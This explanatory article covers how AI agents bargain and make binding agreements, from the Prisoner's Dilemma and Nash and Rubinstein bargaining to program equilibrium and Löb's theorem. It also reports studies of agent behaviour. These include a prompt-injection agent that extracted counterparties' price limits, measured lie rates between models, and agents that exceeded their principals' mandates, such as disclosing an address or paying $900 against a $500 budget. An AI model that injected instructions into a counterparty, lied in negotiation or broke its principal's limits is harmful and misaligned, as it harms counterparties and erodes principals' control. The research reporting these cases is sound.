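# How AI agents negotiate and verify agreements with one another, and whether humans can verify them

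## What two AI agents need in order to have an agreement

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone and can take binding steps, such as making or accepting an offer. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the other side of a negotiation, whether an agent or a human, is its counterparty. Two agents can agree on terms in seconds, but the terms are of little use unless each side has good reason to expect the other to keep them. People get that reason from knowing each other, from reputation and from law. Researchers in computer science, economics and law are working out what could provide it between agents, and whether their principals could check the result.

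Agents already trade for people. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its agents that carry out tasks for users, to more subscribers. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that more American subscribers could now complete purchases inside ChatGPT by approving them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained on both sides over the real belongings of 69 employees, including a folding bicycle.

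Suppose a bicycle's owner will take no less than $40 for it, and a buyer will pay no more than $70. Economists call these limits reservation values, the worst terms a party would accept rather than walk away. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − *p*, so their gains always add up to $30. That $30 is the surplus, the gain a deal creates over no deal, and the price determines only how the parties divide it. At $55, each gains $15, while at $68 the seller gains $28 and the buyer $2.

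Each principal also gives its agent a mandate, which limits what the agent may agree to or disclose. The seller might tell its agent to accept nothing under $40, keep that figure secret, and give out no address until the seller has approved a visit. Real mandates are often vaguer. In September 2026 Muse, Meta's agent, negotiated a sale on Facebook Marketplace for a user named Matt Robb. It agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb did not realise that anyone was coming. When *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) described the case, it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones it already had. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) later traced the visit to a standing message setting; Robb had expected another request for approval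 first. If that account is right, the problem was that Robb had granted more than he knew, not that Muse had ignored its limits. The buyer had no way to tell which had happened.

### Why agreed terms are not enough

Suppose the two agents settle on $55, and the bicycle has to go by courier. If both sides keep their word, each gains $15. A seller who takes the money and keeps the bicycle gains $55, and a buyer who receives the bicycle and never pays gains $70. In either case, the honest party ends up worse off than with no deal.

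Game theorists call this structure the Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a second story that is closer to the bicycle example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, yet both would be happier after a swap. The entry suggests that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome or avoid this dilemma.

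Only the order of the payoffs matters to the argument. The temptation to cheat an honest partner must exceed the reward for mutual honesty, which must exceed the result of mutual cheating, which must exceed the loss of the one who alone was honest. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses 5, 3, 1 and 0 points for the four. Applied to the bicycle, with the seller's points first, they give this table:

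| | Buyer pays | Buyer does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sends the bicycle | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Seller keeps the bicycle | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer pays, the seller gets 5 points by keeping the bicycle and 3 by sending it. If the buyer does not pay, the seller gets 1 by keeping it and 0 by sending it. The seller does better by keeping it in both cases, and the buyer likewise does better by not paying. If both look after their own interest, each gets 1 point when each could have had 3. Promising beforehand does not help, because it does not change the payoffs. Two people can mostly avoid the problem by meeting and exchanging cash and bicycle at the same moment, though a hidden crack in the frame would bring it back. Agents that deal at a distance, for services or deliveries that take time, usually cannot avoid it.

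A commitment, which is a restriction on one's own future actions that others can rely on, would help. Suppose the seller could bind itself to send the bicycle if the buyer pays and to keep it otherwise. The buyer would then get 3 points for paying and 1 for not paying, so it would pay. The seller would give up the chance of 5 points but get 3 instead of the 1 it would have got without the commitment. This works only if the buyer believes the restriction is real. Program equilibrium extends such conditional promises by having players submit programs that can read one another.

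### What holds people to their word, and how much of it carries over

People seldom have perfect commitments, but they still trade, partly because they expect to meet again. Let *d* be the chance, after each deal, that the same two parties will have another. Suppose that a party who has suffered a breach never cooperates again. A party who stays honest then earns 3 points in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). A party who breaches earns 5 points now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty does at least as well whenever *d* is one half or more. The mathematician John Nash described this strategy in comments on the first experiments with the game, around 1950, and noted that it can sustain cooperation when the game has no fixed last round.

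An agent that someone starts for a single sale and then switches off has a *d* close to zero. Punishment also requires memory, and most current agent systems keep no record of how a partner behaved in earlier interactions, according to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025).

Reputation extends the same logic to strangers, since future partners can punish what past partners report. This requires an identity that stays attached to its owner. Humans cannot easily change their faces or their acquaintances, but a sanctioned agent might clone itself and take new credentials. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes this as a lack of "identity friction". With the payoffs above, an agent that cheats in every deal and then gives up *c* points for a new identity earns 5 − *c* per deal, compared with 3 for an honest agent. Cheating therefore earns more whenever *c* is less than 2 and strangers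 still deal with newcomers. Strangers could refuse to deal with newcomers, but that would also harm honest ones.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when an agent does better by working honestly than by cheating and starting over. An agent's reputation has a level (how well others rate it) and a maturity (how long a record stands behind the rating), and both bring in business. At any time the agent can keep working honestly, or it can take a share of the value that customers have entrusted to it and restart at a disadvantage. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but also more to steal. Honesty is the better choice when rebuilding a reputation is slow and expensive. Requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct can also make honesty the better choice, though it makes honest work more expensive too. The result is theoretical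 and applies to any market where participants can abandon one name and take another, which is unusually easy for AI agents.

The remaining way to support an agreement is to enforce it in court. As Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the text of a contract cannot make an agent comply. Written contracts work among people because a breach has consequences. The law does not generally treat an agent as a person that can be liable for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may still be liable. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that penalties would work on the agent itself, because AI agents do not by default value money or liberty, and some are indifferent to their reputation.

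Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that an agent pursuing any goal has a reason to avoid sanctions that would impede that goal, provided the sanctions land on the right agent. They therefore distinguish "thin" identity, which links an action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out one lasting agent with coherent goals among many copies and helpers. Thick identity is harder to establish. In their opening story, a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, the copies consult other companies' models, and some of the programs involved no longer exist by the time investigators call.

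When agents arrange the sale of a bicycle through a platform that knows both principals, existing safeguards still provide much of the protection. The platform can close an account, and a cheated buyer can pursue the seller whatever software the seller used. These safeguards fail when the agent has no lasting principal, when the principal is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, or when compensation cannot undo the harm. Agents can also be altered, so a good record earned by last month's version of an agent is weak evidence about this month's.

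The features that weaken reputation and punishment also give others ways to predict an AI's actions that they could not use on a person. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that one can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory or read its source code. However, *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a reader may be unable to examine the code fully, and that its owner may change it afterwards.

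### Four things to verify

"Verifying an agreement" can mean several different checks, and passing one is no evidence of passing the others.

The buyer's agent has to establish who the counterparty is, whom it acts for, and whether the seller gave it authority to sell. It also has to establish the agreed terms, including the $55 price, which bicycle is being sold, the Friday deadline and whether the lock is included. It then needs to know whether the promise binds each side, meaning that something prevents or penalises a breach. Finally, it has to check whether the money and the bicycle arrived. A signed transcript can prove the terms without showing that the principal authorised them. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the $55 until agreed conditions are met, binds the buyer but does not guarantee the condition of the brakes.

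When a check happens matters as much as what it checks. Suppose a teenager receives a games console after promising not to play until the exams are over. Parent and teenager lock the console in a safe with a timer, and the parent tests the lock before walking away. This is prior verification, which shows in advance that the promise cannot be broken, or at least not easily. The parent could instead install a program that sends a message whenever somebody starts a game. This is later verification, which shows afterwards whether the promise was kept, and it is useful only if the parent can respond to a broken promise. In the bicycle sale, escrow lets the seller confirm before shipping that the money is there, and a courier's receipt shows later that a parcel arrived.

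*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared blocking crimes with reporting them afterwards, in a simulated town of AI agents that could steal, assault and commit arson. In 18 runs with a rule that blocked such actions before they took effect, the rule stopped 341 attempts and no crimes occurred. In other runs, crimes could take effect and victims could report them. A signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% with witnesses alone, and the runs with the record had fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs. Sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In one of the studies, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

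This is weak evidence against punishing agents in general. All the agents ran on one family of models, one agent that the researchers had prompted to stir up conflict received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the researchers had helped design the system they were testing. It does show that near-certain detection need not deter an agent that the penalty doesn't affect. Later remedies may also come too late, since parties can contest or unwind a bad deal "only at human speed", as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts it, and agents may have built further deals on it by then.

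### What a check leaves to trust

The parent who tested the safe knows that the console will stay inside, but not whether the teenager will stay away from games, because a friend down the road may own the same console. The parent has to trust both the mechanism and the context. The mechanism is the lock, the timer and the thickness of the door, and the parent can become nearly certain of it by inspecting it. The context is whatever else determines whether a shut safe means the teenager is keeping the promise. The parent can judge it only from what they know about the teenager and the neighbourhood, and a better lock would not make that judgement more reliable.

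In the same way, a mechanism can verify some parts of an agreement between agents but not others. A courier's signed receipt can prove that a parcel of a certain weight reached a certain address, but not that the parcel contained the agreed bicycle. The mechanism can also fail, especially if one party runs it. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues let a dishonest organisation host the rule-checking for everyone, the host let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. The same cheating achieved nothing when every organisation checked the shared record for itself.

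Better mechanisms can also be hard to follow for the people on whose behalf the checks run. Ciliberto and colleagues propose a system in which an agent must attach a mathematical proof to each action, and a small program allows the action only if the proof is correct. In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent writes its proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The family sees a log but never the agent's reasoning, and Ciliberto and colleagues tell their readers that they don't need to follow the proofs either.

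The spending cap is legible, meaning that a person with reasonable time and training can understand it. The hotel clause is harder to understand than it looks, because its rating comes from an AI model that the parties chose at signing, and the contract treats that rating as the truth. A correct proof shows only that the recorded rating is 7 or more, not that the family would like the hotel. To know what it had agreed to, the family would have to examine the model, its instructions and the formal wording of the clause.

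A person, then, may not be able to follow a check that is sufficient for a machine, and the obvious remedies have drawbacks. Asking a person to approve every action defeats much of the purpose of delegation, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out. Restricting agents to terms that anyone can read would work for the sale of a $55 bicycle, but it would rule out many of the long, conditional agreements for which a firm might want an agent.

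## How agents bargain and what decides who gains

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Most recent experiments study agents built on language models, which generate text in response to text. A principal directs such an agent with written instructions, called a prompt.

### From instructions to a recorded deal

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues built a simulated market whose rules suit the bicycle sale. Each agent's prompt gives its role, a description of the item, its reservation value and the actions it can take. In the bicycle sale, the seller's agent would know the $40 limit and the buyer's agent would know the $70 limit, but neither would know the other's.

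The seller's agent posts a listing price, say $75. The buyer's agent offers $45, perhaps with a message about the worn tyres. The seller's agent comes down to $62, and the buyer's agent goes up to $52. The seller's agent then offers $55, and the buyer's agent accepts. At each turn, an agent first writes out reasoning that the other agent cannot see. It can then make an offer, answer one, send a message, look up past market prices, wait or quit. The negotiation ends when one side accepts or quits, or after ten rounds. The simulator records the price and calculates each side's gain.

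Researchers can measure tactics from the same record. When the seller's agent dropped from $75 to $62, it gave up $13, or 37%, of the $35 it would have gained at its listing price. When the buyer's agent went from $45 to $52, it gave up $7, or 28%, of a possible $25 gain.

In this market, a price binds an agent only if the agent submits it as a formal offer. Offers are harder to identify in ordinary conversation, where "These usually go for about $55" could be an offer, a guess or a remark about the market.

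Software that checks whether agents have reached a deal can miss real agreements, as Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. They had pairs of agents divide two goods, 100 units of each, in either free text or structured messages. Their software counted three failures in 30 free-text negotiations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, but when they read the transcripts, they found that two of the three were real agreements. In one, an agent had confirmed the split as "the agreed-upon allocation" but never wrote the word ACCEPT. In another, the agent wrote ACCEPT on the same line as the figures, but the software looked for it on a line of its own. The third negotiation did fail, with an agent proposing a new split and accepting its own proposal in the same message. The success rate was therefore about 97%, not 90%. An earlier version of the software had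 put it at 70%.

Researchers can correct such a mistake afterwards, but in a real marketplace the buyer's agent might report that it had bought a bicycle when the platform had no record of a sale.

In Albayaydh and Zhao's structured format, every offer must carry a turn number, the proposed terms and a deadline, and every acceptance must identify the offer it accepts. All the structured negotiations ended in agreement, but the terms did not always improve. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other agent had the opposite preference, so the best deal gave each agent all of the good it preferred. Splitting both goods evenly would achieve 75% of the best possible total value. In the negotiations that ended in agreement, Llama 3.1 8B achieved 75% in free text and 76% with structured messages. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, improved from 76% to 84%.

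Models can also fail to format their output correctly. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced valid structured output only 68% of the time. It often added commentary to terms that were otherwise correct.

### What price theory predicts

John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains. For the bicycle, that means choosing the price *p* that maximises (*p* − 40)(70 − *p*). The Nash price is $55, where the product is 225, compared with 200 at $50 or $60.

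Nash derived the rule from four requirements. The deal should leave no surplus unused, and parties in identical positions should gain equally. The deal should also stay the same if a party measures its gains in different units, or if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. Under this rule, the price depends on each party's alternatives. If someone else offers the seller $50, the seller's reservation value rises from $40 to $50, and the Nash price rises to $60 even though the bicycle and the buyer are the same.

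In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling itself, which Nash's rule does not describe. In his model, two parties take turns making offers, and delay makes any deal less valuable. Let *d*, which earlier stood for the chance of another deal, now be the fraction of a deal's value that survives one round of delay. If *d* is 0.9, a deal loses 10% of its value with each round.

Let *x* be the share of the surplus that a party can secure when it makes the offer. A party that refuses an offer makes the next one, so it can expect *x* one round later, which is worth *dx* now. The party making the current offer therefore has to give the other exactly *dx* and keeps 1 − *dx*. This is its share *x*, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

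With *d* = 0.9, the first mover's share is about 52.6%, or $15.79 of the $30 surplus. If the seller goes first, it asks for $55.79 and the buyer accepts immediately, gaining $14.21. If the buyer refused, it could get $15.79 a round later, but that is worth the same $14.21 now. If the buyer goes first, the price is $54.21. As *d* approaches 1, both prices approach the $55 given by Nash's solution.

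A difference in patience can matter more than who goes first. Suppose each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 5% for the seller and still by 10% for the buyer. A seller who moves first then gets (1 − *b*)/(1 − *sb*) of the surplus, where *s* and *b* are the seller's and buyer's discount factors. That share is 69%, which gives a price of $60.69. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid less.

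*Agentic markets* points out that language models do not necessarily play the strategies that such theories derive. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured the gap in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and, before losses from delay, captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. However, they averaged 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic benchmark, and lost between 21% and 34% of that surplus to the delay.

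As in Rubinstein's model, patience also decided who gained, but here it was the patience that the prompt told an agent to show. This accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus. A principal in a hurry can therefore still tell its agent to bargain patiently. The best setting depended on the model and its role, so telling every agent to be as patient as possible would not always work best. If both principals tell their agents to be patient, both may also lose more to delay.

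### Why private limits can block a worthwhile deal

In Rubinstein's basic model each side knows the other's limit, but the bicycle's buyer and seller don't. Suppose the seller can name one final price and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $40 to $110. At $55, the buyer would accept with a probability of 79%, giving the seller an expected gain of $11.79. At $75, the buyer would accept only half the time, but the seller would gain $35 when it did, so the expected gain is $17.50, the highest for any price. Given what it knows, the seller is right to ask for $75, but the buyer's limit is $70, so the buyer refuses and the $30 surplus is lost.

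Another procedure might save this particular deal, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can save all of them. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one item. Each party knows its own limit, and knows only a range of possible values and their probabilities for the other's. The two limits are independent, and each can fall anywhere within its range. The ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Both parties care only about their expected gain in money. Under these conditions no procedure can meet all of the following requirements:

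- the item changes hands whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, and only then;
- each party does best by reporting its true limit, if the other does too;
- neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its limit;
- no outsider puts in money.

The honesty requirement does not exclude ordinary haggling, in which people bluff. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can design a procedure that asks both parties for their limits and produces the same results when they answer honestly. If haggling could always secure the worthwhile deals, so could that procedure.

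Suppose a platform tries to satisfy all four requirements by asking both parties for their limits and, if trade is worthwhile, charging the buyer the seller's limit and paying the seller the buyer's limit. Neither party can gain by lying, because a party's report never sets the price it pays or receives. But if the seller's limit is $40 and the buyer's is $70, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $70, so the platform must supply the other $30.

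The loss can be substantial. If both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the best possible procedure allows a trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of that maximum. The bicycle sells if the maximum is $100, which requires a gap of $25, but not if the maximum is $160, which requires a gap of $40. On average, this procedure captures about 84% of the possible gains.

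The problem disappears if the ranges of possible buyer and seller limits don't overlap. For example, if everyone knows that any buyer would pay at least $60 and any seller would accept $50, a fixed price of $55 always works. Using cryptography to compare the two limits in secret doesn't remove the problem, because a party can still enter a false limit.

The theorem assumes that agents respond to incentives, but language models do so unevenly. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. The winning agent bid its true value in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. The item went to the right bidder every time, so checking only who won would have missed this difference.

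### Models and tactics that gain more

Bergemann and colleagues had five models bargain with one another, and with copies of themselves, over 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A worthwhile deal was possible for 400 of the listings. The table shows each model's average share of the surplus in completed deals and the bicycle price that share would correspond to.

| Model | Share as buyer | Bicycle price | Share as seller | Bicycle price |
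|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.2% | $56 | 77.0% | $63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | $57 | 72.6% | $62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | $59 | 49.6% | $55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | $60 | 57.7% | $57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | $63 | 57.6% | $57 |

When selling, o3 opened at about three times its own limit, which would be $122 for the bicycle, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. o3 then conceded faster than any other seller. Despite its high opening prices, it had the highest rate of completed deals as a seller, 96%, and also as a buyer, 98%. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and had the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest rate of completed deals, 86%. Against o3 it kept less than 12% of the surplus, the equivalent of paying $66.50 for the bicycle.

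The experiment cannot show that the high openings caused the gains, because the five models differ in many other ways. Every agent's prompt also included advice to open aggressively and pace its concessions. Sellers had an advantage because they posted the first price, but the size of that advantage depended on the model. The seller got 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, which is close to what the first mover would get in Rubinstein's model with *d* = 0.9, and 67.7% when o3 bargained with itself.

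In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) varied the agents' instructions but used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, throughout. Entrants from dozens of countries wrote the prompts for a competition run from MIT. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in more than 180,000 negotiations.

An earlier version of the analysis, covering about 120,000 negotiations, used another AI model to score each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. Warm agents reached deals more often, which earned them more points overall in the rental and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one term against another. When they did reach a deal, though, warm agents got a smaller share of the value than other agents, and dominant agents got a larger one. The overall winner's prompt had it work through its goals, its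 walk-away point and the counterparty's likely priorities before making offers, and keep that reasoning to itself, rather than rely mainly on warmth or dominance.

An agent can be friendly without conceding quickly, so the benefit of warmth need not conflict with Gemini 2.5 Flash's poor results as a buyer. A seller's agent, for example, can sympathise about the worn tyres while holding its price at $62. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, the competition's co-author, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

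Researchers disagree about whether the model or the prompt matters more to a principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, while *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that prompting an agent to be patient had the strongest influence. Both results may be right, because the answer depends on how much the models differ and which instructions the researchers try.

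### Agents against people

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people and AI agents play the same trading game. Three players each held coloured chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value for every other colour. Players took turns proposing exchanges, for a total of nine proposals, and the others accepted or refused each one. The researchers paid 216 people according to their gains, then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and purpose-built Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent lists the values other players might place on the chips, rules out those that contradict the players' decisions, and proposes the exchange with the highest expected gain for itself.

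In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the best possible total gain and groups of GPT-4o agents 62%. The Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80% across the versions. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals by bargaining differently. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left much of the gain to the others, who usually accepted. People proposed exchanges closer to an even split and were refused more often. The Bayesian agents asked for a lot and were often refused, but still gained the most.

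The experiment did not test whether a person could exploit GPT-4o's caution, because no group mixed people with machines. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, business-school students at the end of a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5, first over the price of a property. In 68 of these negotiations, balanced for who spoke first and for the agent's set-up, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus as buyer and the students took 39.7%. A buyer's agent that took the same share of the surplus in the bicycle sale would pay about $52.

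The students did better at negotiating a job offer with seven terms, for which they had just been coached. They took 53.8% of the surplus across 40 negotiations, but the difference from GPT-5 was not statistically significant. These were class exercises with no money at stake. More capable models have appeared since GPT-5, and an untrained seller facing one of them would probably do no better than these students.

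### Leaked limits, lies and broken mandates

An agent that bargains well can still cost its principal money by revealing the worst price the principal would accept. A counterparty can cause this through prompt injection, which means writing a message that the agent's language model treats as an instruction. This can work because the model receives both its principal's instructions and the counterparty's messages as text. A person told to "state the highest price you would accept" during a negotiation would probably recognise the trick.

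One entrant in the MIT competition built an agent around this method, called Inject+Voss, which got its counterparties to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. When a counterparty proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question the negotiation writer Chris Voss recommends. If the bicycle buyer's agent revealed its $70 limit, a seller's agent could refuse any offer below $69 and leave the buyer a gain of $1.

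Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it did not win because the competition also scored the impression agents left on their counterparties, and it ranked near the bottom on that measure. A seller who won't deal with the same buyer again might not care about that impression. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may resist such messages better. Principals can also reduce the risk by keeping the exact limit out of the prompt and having a separate program check each acceptance against it. The agent then cannot reveal the limit directly, although the offers it refuses still provide some information about it.

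Agents also lie to each other. In *PieArena*'s negotiations between models, lie rates ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 34%. Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 23% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator with only a price to discuss must rely on claims the other side cannot check, such as a rival quote. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share. The bicycle buyer's agent should therefore give little weight to a claim that an unnamed person has offered $65.

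An agent may agree to terms its user didn't authorize. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had buyer and seller agents negotiate over real consumer products. In one case, described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. The same research found that buyers whose agents were weaker than the sellers' paid about 2% more than they would have with equally capable agents. On a $55 bicycle, that is $1.10, or 7% of the buyer's $15 gain.

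Agents broke their limits less often in Bergemann and colleagues' market. When a worthwhile deal existed, every model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. When none existed, pressure from a strong counterparty led to more violations, with GPT-4.1 selling below its limit in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. Some of these errors may come from poor arithmetic, but models' arithmetic has improved quickly. In *PieArena*, GPT-4.1's calculations were correct only 5.4% of the time, while GPT-5.2's were always correct. Principals can already prevent these violations with a short program that compares the price with the limit and refuses any deal that breaks it.

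## Programs that read each other's code before they act

A short program can hold an agent to its own principal's limits, and it could do more if the counterparty could read it. Suppose one program decides whether the seller ships the bicycle, another decides whether the buyer pays, and each party can read the other's program. Each could then decide whether to ship or pay based on what the other's program will do.

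Game theorists study this possibility as a program game. It starts from an ordinary game, here the bicycle sale with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, but each principal submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs a move. Cooperating means sending the bicycle or paying for it, and defecting means keeping the bicycle or the money. The two moves determine the points as before. In a program equilibrium, neither principal could score more by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

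Researchers arrived at this idea several times, beginning with R. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. The model suits cases in which both sides have a reason to show their code. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a charity that publishes the program it uses to choose its donations. Rival trading firms, by contrast, hide their programs, because what one firm gains another usually loses. The model assumes that each program can read all of the other's code and that this is the code actually running, and both assumptions need separate support.

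CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever code they read. A pair of DefectBots is an equilibrium, because no program can score more than 1 point against DefectBot. Letting programs read each other's code therefore adds better equilibria but keeps the bad one from the original game.

### Comparing the text

All four researchers found the same simple program, which later writers call CliqueBot:

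```
CliqueBot(other program):
    if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

If both principals submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each gets 3 points. If the buyer submits anything else, the seller's CliqueBot defects, so the buyer gets 1 point if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, and the same reasoning applies to the seller, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The two sides cooperate in a single sale without future dealings, a reputation or a court. CliqueBot needs a copy of its own text for the comparison, but programmers have long known how to write a program that reproduces its own text, called a quine.

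Suppose the buyer's programmer types one extra space. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each principal gets 1 point, although both programmers meant to cooperate. The same thing happens if one programmer words the rule as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it also happens if one program is written in C++ and the other in Python.

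Two principals who can talk beforehand could agree on one program text, much as they would sign two copies of one contract. That is harder for strangers who write their programs at different times. A program could carry a list of acceptable texts, but *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) objects that somebody must then work out whom to trust before the program runs. Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. In an early tournament, many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. The winning entry, as Oesterheld remembers it, contained such words and defected anyway.

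### Which agreements programs can sustain

Comparing texts can support far more than simple cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a result that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) restates for any number of players. It uses a player's minimax value, which is the most the player can get when all the others choose their moves to keep that player's score as low as possible. In the bicycle sale this is 1 point, because the other side can always defect, and the best reply is to defect too.

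According to the theorem, a set of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce those payoffs by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary, and each player gets at least its minimax value. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems.

Suppose, for example, that each program first checks whether the other's text is the one the parties agreed on, and defects if it is not. If both checks pass, the seller's program cooperates 60% of the time and the buyer's always cooperates. The seller then averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 points, and the buyer averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The buyer can't gain by submitting a different program, because the seller's program would then defect and leave the buyer with at most 1 point. The seller could cut its cooperation to one time in three, which would give it an average of 4.33 points and the buyer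 exactly 1.

The same reasoning applies to the price. If either side can refuse to trade, which gives both a gain of zero, programs can sustain any price from $40 to $70. Nash's $55 is one of these. The theorem shows that agents that can read each other's programs can bind themselves to whatever they agree on, but it does not determine what they will agree on. If the seller's program will trade only at $65 and the buyer's only at $45, the bicycle will not sell, even if both programs are readable. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about such theorems, which game theorists often treat as good news, because the equilibria include many in which some player does very badly.

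### Proving what the other program will do

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's programmer wrote it. Barasz and colleagues studied one that they called FairBot. Later papers call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
DupocBot(other program):
    search for a proof that the other program cooperates with me
    if the search finds one, cooperate
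    otherwise, defect
```

A proof here is a series of steps in a formal system, each of which a computer can check. The usual system is Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms about whole numbers. Because a computer can encode any text as a number, it can turn a statement about programs into a statement about numbers, which can then be proved in the system.

DupocBot easily finds a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too. It finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, because that statement is false and a sound system proves only true statements. For the same reason, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Extra spaces in the other program's code make no difference, since they do not change what the program does.

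It is much harder to work out what two DupocBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. One might expect both proof searches to fail, because each seems to depend on the result of the other.

The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can also prove P.

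The condition does not always hold, though it sounds as if it should. When P is "0 = 1", the statement "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem leads to the same conclusion, because a system that proved its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1.

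The proof of the theorem uses a statement that refers to itself. Let L be the statement "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can prove L, and by checking that proof it can also prove that L has a proof. Together, these two results prove P. The theorem assumes that if P has a proof, P is true, so P is true. Therefore, if L has a proof, then P is true, and this is statement L. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it proves L, and from L it proves P.

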